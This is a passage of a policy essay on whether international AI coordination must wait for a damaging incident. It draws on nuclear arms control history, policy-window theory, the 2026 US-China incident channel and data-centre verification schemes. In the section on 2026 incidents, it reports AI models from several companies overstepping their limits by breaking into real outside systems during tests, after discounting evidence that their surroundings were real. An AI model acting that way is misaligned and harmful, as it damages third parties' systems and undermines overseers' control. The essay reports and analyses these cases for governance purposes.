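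The same scientists had less success with warheads. In July 1989, Velikhov and Cochran arranged a test in which a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from a nuclear warhead on a cruiser 70 metres away. American researchers later showed how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from traces in its graphite. A government laboratory confirmed the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it yet. A verification method can be ready for decades before governments want it, as the seismologists who prepared the test ban network also found.

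Von Hippel and colleagues treat experts and fear as compatible explanations. They date their involvement to the early 1980s, when tension was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis and about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The experts became involved because of the general danger and did not need to know about any particular near-miss.

### Policy windows

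John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) combines shocks and preparation in one theory. Kingdon, an American political scientist, drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called this opportunity a policy window. Because these windows usually close soon, someone has to be ready to push a proposal through while one is open.

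A disaster can give an existing proposal a chance of adoption by drawing attention to a problem, but so can an election or a new leader. The nuclear accident conventions of September 1986 fit the disaster explanation, since the IAEA already had guidelines when Chernobyl exploded. The INF inspections fit the new-leader explanation better, since Reagan had proposed the zero option more than three years before Gorbachev came to power.

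By October 1991, the collapse of the Soviet economy had made selling weapons uranium attractive, and Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written a book on uranium markets, had a proposal ready. At a workshop in Washington that month, he suggested to a Soviet official that Moscow dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting programme disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, between 1993 and 2013.

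Kingdon's theory also explains why the biological weapons protocol failed after the anthrax letters of 2001. The problem was obvious and the draft was complete, but the American government opposed the draft. But the theory can explain any failure this way, because someone can always conclude afterwards that the politics were unfavourable. To test it properly, someone would have to judge the politics before knowing the result.

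Kingdon was also writing about one country. An arms control agreement needs a policy window to open in at least two countries at once, and a shock may open one while closing another. Hiroshima led the United States to propose international control and the Soviet Union to hurry to build a bomb. By contrast, when the Bush administration agreed to destroy all American chemical weapons after the Gulf War of 1991, the Soviet government had already accepted strict inspections.

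### When a near-miss looks like a success

All these explanations assume that people recognise a close call as a warning. Experiments by the researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that they often do not. For a 2008 article, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one. In another experiment, people who had heard about earlier near-misses took bigger risks with a simulated Mars rover, even though they knew the odds of failure.

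Later work with Matthew Cronin found that people who heard that a house had come through earlier hurricanes unharmed were less inclined to protect themselves from the next one. When the story also made clear how easily the house could have been damaged, the effect could reverse. The same near-miss can therefore make people more or less careful, depending on whether they think the system worked or luck prevented a disaster.

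The first reaction is common in discussions of nuclear weapons. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, describes an "optimistic view" of the Cuban missile crisis in which the American system was so reliable that the close calls did not endanger it. Harold Brown expressed a similar view in 1980 when he assured Carter that people would catch the computers' mistakes. Kennedy and Khrushchev reacted differently to Cuba, perhaps because they had lived for days with the possibility that they would fail. But the experiments tested individuals making small decisions, so they can suggest but not prove why governments ignore near-misses.

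Organisations have further reasons not to learn. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces and found that officers had reasons to play down mistakes that might damage their careers or their service, while secrecy kept others from hearing about them. On 28 October 1962, as the missile crisis was ending, a test tape simulating a missile launch from Cuba led American radar operators to briefly report a real one. Seventeen years later, simulated data again appeared as a real attack, this time on NORAD's screens.

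The embarrassment of Petrov's superiors in 1983 fits Sagan's account. Even when an organisation does learn, it may not need to involve its rival, as when the American Air Force set up a separate site for testing software.

The 1967 collisions between American and Soviet navy ships were harder to explain away. Officers on both sides had seen the ships hit each other, and more encounters were certain to follow. Neither navy could prevent another collision on its own, so both had a reason to negotiate.

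## 2023 to 2026: AI incidents and the first agreements between governments

The first agreements between governments about the dangers of AI came before any serious accident. In 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems several times, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. They had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so the incidents did not prompt the talks, though they may have influenced what the two governments discussed. None of these agreements gives anyone the right to check whether governments are complying.

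### Bletchley and the statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies to address them.

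No AI disaster had prompted the summit. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and in the spring of 2023 many prominent researchers had publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction. These warnings and the speed of progress were enough to bring rival governments together, but the declaration required very little of them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed government testing of new models. The testing depended on the companies' cooperation.

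The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated members of an advisory panel. Like the seismologists' work on the nuclear test ban, the report did not bind any government, but it summarised existing research rather than designing a monitoring system.

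American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in an earlier round of talks and treated AI as a security problem, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States.

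On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments already shared a worry about military AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points to a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

The Lima statement required little of either side. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and China had shown no sign of wanting to let a machine decide. The commitment would also be very hard to verify, because satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether a general or a computer program will give the order to fire.

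### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

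Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini models had done much the same (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). In July, a group of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, call such incidents unprecedented and report that they added urgency to calls for independent safety evaluations.

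The best-documented delay in disclosure involved a government's own data. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

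The known harm from these incidents was small, so most of them were closer to near-misses than to disasters. None brought two governments into a confrontation. None exposed an arms control violation either, because no arms control agreement limited what the models could do. Unlike the warship collisions of 1967, the AI incidents mostly revealed problems that companies and national regulators could fix domestically, through more careful testing or stricter laws.

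### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

Preparations for new American-Chinese talks began before the summer's incidents. Around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cited a Reuters report that trade negotiators were now handling AI for both governments. According to the commentary, this was because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok point out that they did not formally set it up at that stage.

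On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, quotes Bessent as saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

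The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, the issue China most wanted to reopen. The first Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

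Late on the night of 25 September, the White House announced a regular AI dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China announced both on 26 September, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary dated 25 September, had reported before either announcement that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

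The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), differ slightly. The American text covers "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text covers "AI" and promises it "in November". The difference in names would matter if either government later argued that the agreement didn't cover an incident involving an ordinary model. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

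Neither government gave details quickly. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). On 12 November the two countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models. As of 17 November they had not announced a date for the November exchange.

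Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Apparently, neither government had announced by early December that the promised exchange had taken place or that the channel was working. The leaders were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Such a commitment would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

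The evidence for the agreement is weaker than Bessent's confidence suggests. In the official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Bessent also described the commitment in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then only "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might violate only the first version.

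Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be harder still, because a person who approves hundreds of an AI system's recommendations an hour may not control any of the decisions, despite being involved in all of them.

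### What the channel still lacks

The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents is a closer precedent for the AI incident channel than the hotline of 1963, to which some people have compared it, because the agreement specified which events each side had to report. Washington and Beijing have published no such list for AI, nor have they said who will staff the channel or what a government should do once it receives an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what an alert would contain.

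Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it gets into a Shanghai hospital's network. If Washington says nothing, Beijing may discover the intrusion and mistake it for an attack. If Washington sends an alert, it admits that an American system broke in, and may reveal what the system can do. Without an agreed threshold for sending alerts, each government would have to weigh these risks for the first time during an emergency. EconoTimes summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading.

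Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the alert. The CIA's reasons in 1961 for thinking that Moscow would believe a warning about a stray missile apply less well to computer intrusions. Governments routinely spy on each other's networks, and one that was about to be caught could blame a runaway AI. The channel provides no way to examine the model, the company's records or the affected computers.

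The companies that build AI models may learn of an incident before governments do, and a government can only pass on what it knows. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. During a similar delay, even a fully staffed line between Washington and Beijing would be useless unless the company told the US government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap in the proposal. He thought the channel could easily be set up as a confidence-building measure, but doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. China has left earlier American calls unanswered.

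Others are more hopeful. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the same reporters that this could become the first American-Chinese arrangement specifically for AI crises. He argued that the two countries need to recognise shared vulnerabilities for it to work, but don't need to trust each other first. He suggested naming contacts in advance and agreeing on how to classify incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that revealed nothing sensitive.

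Lonergan argues that the dialogue and channel "do not represent a form of AI arms control". They limit neither country's AI, leave the balance of power between the two countries unchanged, and have no means of enforcement or verification. She recommends judging them as confidence-building measures. This seems right, though the channel alone is only a communication link. Sharing good practice in testing would reveal slightly more about each country's work, because each government would learn something about how the other examines its models.

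The American government does not want the talks to lead to much more than this. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent did want to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, but China's summary of the agenda did not mention them. Outside government, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, on 24 November that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on what companies should test would not by itself let either government check whether the other country's companies had done the tests.

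### Did the incidents bring about the agreement?

The Medicare breach in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July cannot explain why the United States and China began talks on AI. Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in May, reviving talks that the two governments had held in 2024.

The summer's incidents are a more plausible explanation for the channel. China's announcement in May mentioned only a general dialogue, and Bessent proposed incident alerts in September, after the incidents. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American officials intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask companies in both countries to share information about threats. These subjects are close to what had gone wrong over the summer.

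In their reported remarks, however, the officials did not name any incident as the reason. Bessent compared the proposal to "any cross-border activity" and spoke generally about transparency. Xi's government spoke of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The journalists Lim and Kok, not the officials, connected the Hugging Face attack to growing demands for safety measures. President Bush, by contrast, publicly cited the Gulf War when he changed the American position on chemical weapons in 1991.

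Other pressures also pushed the two governments towards an announcement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a widely discussed call for a slowdown on 12 September. Bessent has also alleged that Chinese models helped carry out cyberattacks, so the administration had reasons to want warnings from Beijing that were unrelated to American companies' accidents. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. That explanation flatters China, but an American government that felt secure in its lead might have been less interested in talks.

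The summit schedule matters too. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and planned to meet again in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Leaders like something to announce at a summit, and an incident channel was easier to agree on than chips or tariffs. When summits are this frequent, a summit will soon follow any AI incident.

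The incidents most likely helped turn a planned conversation about AI into a proposal for alerts. China accepted the proposal within a week but gave up little by doing so, because the two governments had not decided what the alerts would require. Internal records might later show that a particular breach persuaded Bessent or He. For now, the evidence that the incidents caused the channel is weaker than the evidence that the Cuban missile crisis hastened the hotline.

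### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

Two wider initiatives followed in November. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

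The Paris Call improves on the American-Chinese channel because the companies themselves have promised to share alerts. Outside testing is also closer to verification than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, since an independent tester could find something that a company had missed or hidden. But the words "where appropriate" allow a company to refuse, and nobody has a right to insist. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, whose models had entered other organisations' systems that year.

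On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such oversight could eventually include inspectors or compulsory tests, but his call does not bind any government.

China has said it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Xinhua reported that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this on 28 September, two days after the channel was announced. Trump takes the opposite view. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen, four days before Guterres spoke, that regulation could hold back innovation. Without American support, a UN framework would have no authority over the American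 companies whose models caused the incidents of 2026.

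## Whether AI coordination must wait for a damaging incident

The AI agreements so far include no verification, and some specialists conclude that binding rules will probably have to wait for a disaster. Others want governments to agree before serious harm occurs. Several American critics think signing a treaty with China would be a mistake at any time.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), of the British policy institute Chatham House, make the most detailed case for expecting binding rules only after a crisis, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Governments also lack the experts and computers to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI safety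 institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

They think a crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction unacceptable. They do not want one to happen, and they say that preparing for one is second-best to reaching an agreement beforehand.

The three main cases that Wilkinson and colleagues studied had very different results. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and regulators understood why. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, new rules on how much capital banks must hold. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used malicious software to lock files for ransom and hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its defences, but the attack led to very little international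 governance. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals, though UN experts had drawn up the relevant norms two years earlier. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines.

Only the financial crisis led to substantial international rules, and Basel III leaves bank supervision to national regulators. None of the three cases involved rivals revealing military secrets to each other.

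The cases also can't show that a crisis is necessary, because all three had one. To test that claim, we would also need to look at quiet periods. One of the paper's other examples counts against it. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce a group of gases used in refrigeration, though no sudden disaster had forced them to act. They could move quickly because a draft had existed for years. The superpowers likewise accepted inspectors in Antarctica in 1959 and at their long-range missile bases in 1991 without a recent scare. Wilkinson and colleagues usually say that progress "may only become possible" after a crisis, which is easier to defend than saying that progress requires one.

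Their advice does not depend on whether coordination can come only after a damaging incident. They want governments to draft treaties now, with a fixed core and optional parts to suit different emergencies. States would agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable and which events would trigger emergency powers to demand data from companies or restrict a system. AI safety institutes would have a formal role in crisis response, so that leaders knew whose technical judgement to trust.

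A useful draft requires states to agree on its main obligations and how to manage compliance, but they are deadlocked on both. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments can explore a text more freely while it doesn't commit them to anything. The seismologists who designed the test ban's monitoring network worked under that kind of arrangement for years. But a finished text can still fail, as the biological weapons protocol did in 2001.

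### Why some disasters lead to treaties

International agreements have followed some disasters within months and others hardly at all. Five conditions seem to make an agreement more likely: an institution that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments willing to cooperate, and a workable solution that already exists.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone loss, 1985–1987 | COVID-19 | A serious AI incident now |
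|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization, but with little power | None with similar standing |
| Clear cause | Yes | Strongly suspected | Origin disputed | May depend on company records |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Willing governments | Yes | Yes, after long resistance | Partly | Doubtful |
| Ready solution | Voluntary guidelines | Substitute chemicals | Vaccines, but no agreed way to share them | Partly developed |
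| Result | Two conventions in five months | Binding cuts | A treaty text after more than three years, without the United States | Unknown |

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the highest severity rating, as Chernobyl had. Governments responded with a non-binding action plan. Less of the harm crossed borders than after Chernobyl, and the conventions that Chernobyl had prompted already existed.

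The discovery of the ozone hole, a popular example of a shock that worked, probably added to public pressure for the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but the treaty might have followed anyway. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Industry resisted limits for a decade. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, later came out in favour of international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole did not figure in the Montreal talks because scientists had not yet established its cause.

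Judged by these conditions, the prospects for AI look poor. No institution has the expertise and standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and the two leading countries see AI as a contest. However, the conditions come from a handful of cases, and they overlap. Governments' willingness is also easier to judge once the result is known.

The successful agreements also required little intrusion. Governments report their own accidents under the Chernobyl convention and their own production of chemicals under the Montreal agreement. An AI treaty that allowed inspectors into a rival's data centres would be much more intrusive.

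### Agreement before harm

Advocates of "anticipatory arms control" want limits on a technology before its worst uses appear. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers' statement, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), asks developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The principles are not binding, but a company could follow them without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act.

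States have rarely limited weapons that neither side yet had. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it, and its rivals hide theirs, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is already emerging or in use, and it is too late to prevent a race. Early limits appeal mainly to a leader that suspects its advantage will be short-lived.

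Canfil tests the argument on weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. The superpowers signed treaties on both in the 1970s, and neither treaty followed a scare. But weather weapons were not entirely hypothetical, because the United States had already seeded clouds over Vietnam to make rain. Both militaries also had little use for the banned weapons, whereas governments want advanced AI far more.

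A rival's progress may be easier to anticipate in AI because companies sell their models, so rivals can test them and estimate who is ahead, though laboratories also keep stronger models to themselves. Canfil's theory suggests that American leaders would be more interested in early limits if they expected China to catch up soon.

Wan and colleagues also want governments to act early, particularly on autonomous weapons. They think strong verification requires mutual trust while both sides feel vulnerable, and they would try to create those conditions rather than wait for them. Their model is the Oslo Process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. The participating states first agreed on the goal, gave themselves two years, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and admitted campaign groups to the talks. The convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China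 are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since.

A similar treaty on AI would leave out the countries that build the most advanced systems. It could still matter if it included states that control parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, which makes machines that chipmakers need. It could also establish rules that the larger powers might adopt later.

### The case against signing

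Some opponents of an AI treaty support talks with China. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports crisis channels and discussion of shared risks. It warns that formal limits would hold back whichever country obeyed them. Its two examples are the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which Japan renounced in 1934, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

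The naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention show that a treaty can fail, but they are weaker evidence that a treaty disarmed the side that complied. The United States did not build all the warships that the naval treaties allowed until after Congress authorised them in 1934, and it had given up biological weapons on its own before the convention existed. Cheating is still a real risk, and a good reason not to sign an important limit that nobody can check.

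McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks China would use safety talks to seek American technology. At the 2024 talks, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* uses the history of arms control to help explain China's attitude. It argues that American and Soviet negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has never experienced such a crisis.

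McGuire's argument overlooks the agreement on inspectors in Antarctica and the progress on a test ban before 1962. But McGuire does not recommend waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, because that would risk disaster. McGuire instead proposes tightening export controls until the American lead in AI grows from about eight months to 18 or 24, so that China would fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides.

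A wider lead over China might persuade it to negotiate, but the Soviet record suggests this approach is risky, because China could instead spend more on catching up. The Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan when it was behind, and later put off the SALT talks until it expected to catch up soon. Supporters of pressure can point to the INF Treaty, which followed the arrival of American missiles in Europe, but Moscow made its large concessions only under a new leader.

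Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits on AI altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. They also think AI is impossible to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change an inspector could find. They would instead deny China the chips, factory equipment and expertise that advanced AI needs.

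Their alternative, keeping chips from China, also needs verification, because someone has to know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg describe how smugglers and cloud services get around the controls. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably count many of them for a treaty. If they can't, both the controls and a treaty will have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing about enforcement. The Allies knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the wars and failed to stop it, so better inspectors would not have been enough.

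### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Waiting for a first serious harm assumes that people will be able to respond afterwards. Governments were still intact and able to negotiate after a disaster as terrible as Chernobyl, but they might not be after an engineered virus spread or an AI system escaped human control.

Suppose each serious AI incident has a probability r of being a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. If the world does recover, the incident leads to an effective agreement with probability q. If no agreement follows, everyone waits for the next incident. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the agreement is

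r / [r + (1 − r)q]

If r is 1 percent and q is 10 percent, this is about 9 percent. If preparation raises q to 50 percent, it falls to about 2 percent. The numbers are invented, and r might rise as AI becomes more capable. But they show why someone who expects a crisis to be necessary still has reason to prepare, and why someone who thinks r is large should not want to wait for one.

The cause of an AI disaster may also be hard to establish. Radioactive fallout over Sweden could be traced to a reactor, but a failure involving AI may have several causes. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Wan and colleagues report that Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, and that journalists who investigated the strike blamed outdated information in an AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military site. People could blame the software or the officers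 who failed to update its data or question its advice.

Company records could make some AI incidents easier to reconstruct than a disease outbreak. Anthropic was able to examine what its models had done during the break-ins of 2026. But another government would have to trust that the company had kept complete records and shown all of them.

Private ownership is another difference. As Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the heads of a few companies can decide to release a powerful model to the public, and nuclear weapons offer no real equivalent. American chemical manufacturers accepted international inspectors, but they did not depend on selling nerve gas, whereas advanced models are the main business of several AI companies.

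AI also changes much faster than inspection systems have developed. McGuire estimates that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, they would double 18 times in the six years governments took to strengthen nuclear safeguards after the Gulf War. This figure is rough, because no single measure of capability is very precise, but a test designed for today's models could be useless before a treaty came into force. Rules about data centres might last longer, because even new models need chips, buildings and electricity.

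A shock could also make governments more secretive. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how a military crisis caused by AI might lead to retaliation, giving other AI systems more chances to fail and worsen the conflict. An attack that disabled a country's banks would also show governments what AI can do. Some would want to ban such a weapon and others would want to own it, as happened after Hiroshima.

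### Checking large computers

Governments and companies could develop verification methods without first agreeing on a treaty. Large data centres are the most promising target. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, it should be possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules on how data centres develop and run AI. Much less progress is likely on drones and other mobile devices, according to the report, because militaries will not want foreigners examining their weapons.

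In one scheme it describes, engineers would install special-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres, and the two sides would set up another data centre that both had verified.

1. Each country lists its large data centres and the AI chips in them.
2. The devices record a digital fingerprint of the work that the chips do. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data. It does not reveal the data, but changing the data would change the code.
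3. The operator later declares what the chips were doing, for example training a particular model.
4. The jointly verified data centre reruns random pieces of that work without showing inspectors the model, and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints.

The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the pieces are false and the data centre checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

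1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the pieces were false, checking 300 would detect the cheating about 95 percent of the time. Engineers would still have to allow for small numerical differences between runs and prevent tampering with the devices.

The method works only where the devices are installed. A government could put smuggled chips in a building it had not declared, much as Iraq enriched uranium at undeclared sites. Inspectors would therefore also need records of chip production and sales, satellite images, data on electricity use, and a way to visit suspicious sites.

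Baker thinks these problems could be managed if people prepare for them. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their missile bases, so listing data centres would not be an unprecedented sacrifice. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what governments already accept for nuclear safeguards, if the rules cover only the largest computing jobs. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend quickly once they want to.

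Counting computing power also has limits, and any threshold based on it would need regular revision. Daley (2026) imagines in *Proving the Negative* an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. But better methods let developers get the same result with less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a run that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only an eighth as many three years later, and could fall below the threshold. Some models also improve when they spend more time on a question after training, which a rule about training would not cover.

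A record of computing also would not show how a finished model behaves. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this problem with the INF inspections, which used physical measurements to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. No comparable measurement shows what a military AI system will do in a war.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Regular reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. An adversary could store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI. The inspected country would then want to share less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents at home could cite that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying again.

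To slow this cycle, Daley wants designers to measure what each monitoring method reveals beyond whether a country is complying. The inspected country should be able to see what the system has collected and kept. Independent teams should also test ways to cheat, using assumptions that both sides accept beforehand. That would make it harder for opponents to exaggerate theoretical ways of cheating, such as hiding a nuclear test in a huge cavern.

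The scientists behind the nuclear test ban's monitoring network had two decades for this sort of work. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin in separate national projects or unofficial exchanges. The tests should also measure how quickly a monitoring system gives warning. Discovering a banned training run after it has ended would have limited use, because the developer could already have copied the model.

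Better communication requires less new technology. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that the existing defence link is slow, its users lack AI expertise, and the two governments have no shared definitions of an incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of risks, drawing on the two countries' maritime safety talks. Those talks are a modest precedent, given China's record of suspending military contacts. Regular meetings would at least let specialists work out definitions before they needed them.

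### What requires a political decision

Leaders can let engineers test a monitoring device in a commercial data centre without giving up much. They would give up more by opening a military data centre or stopping a training run that the armed forces want, and they would have to make either decision themselves.

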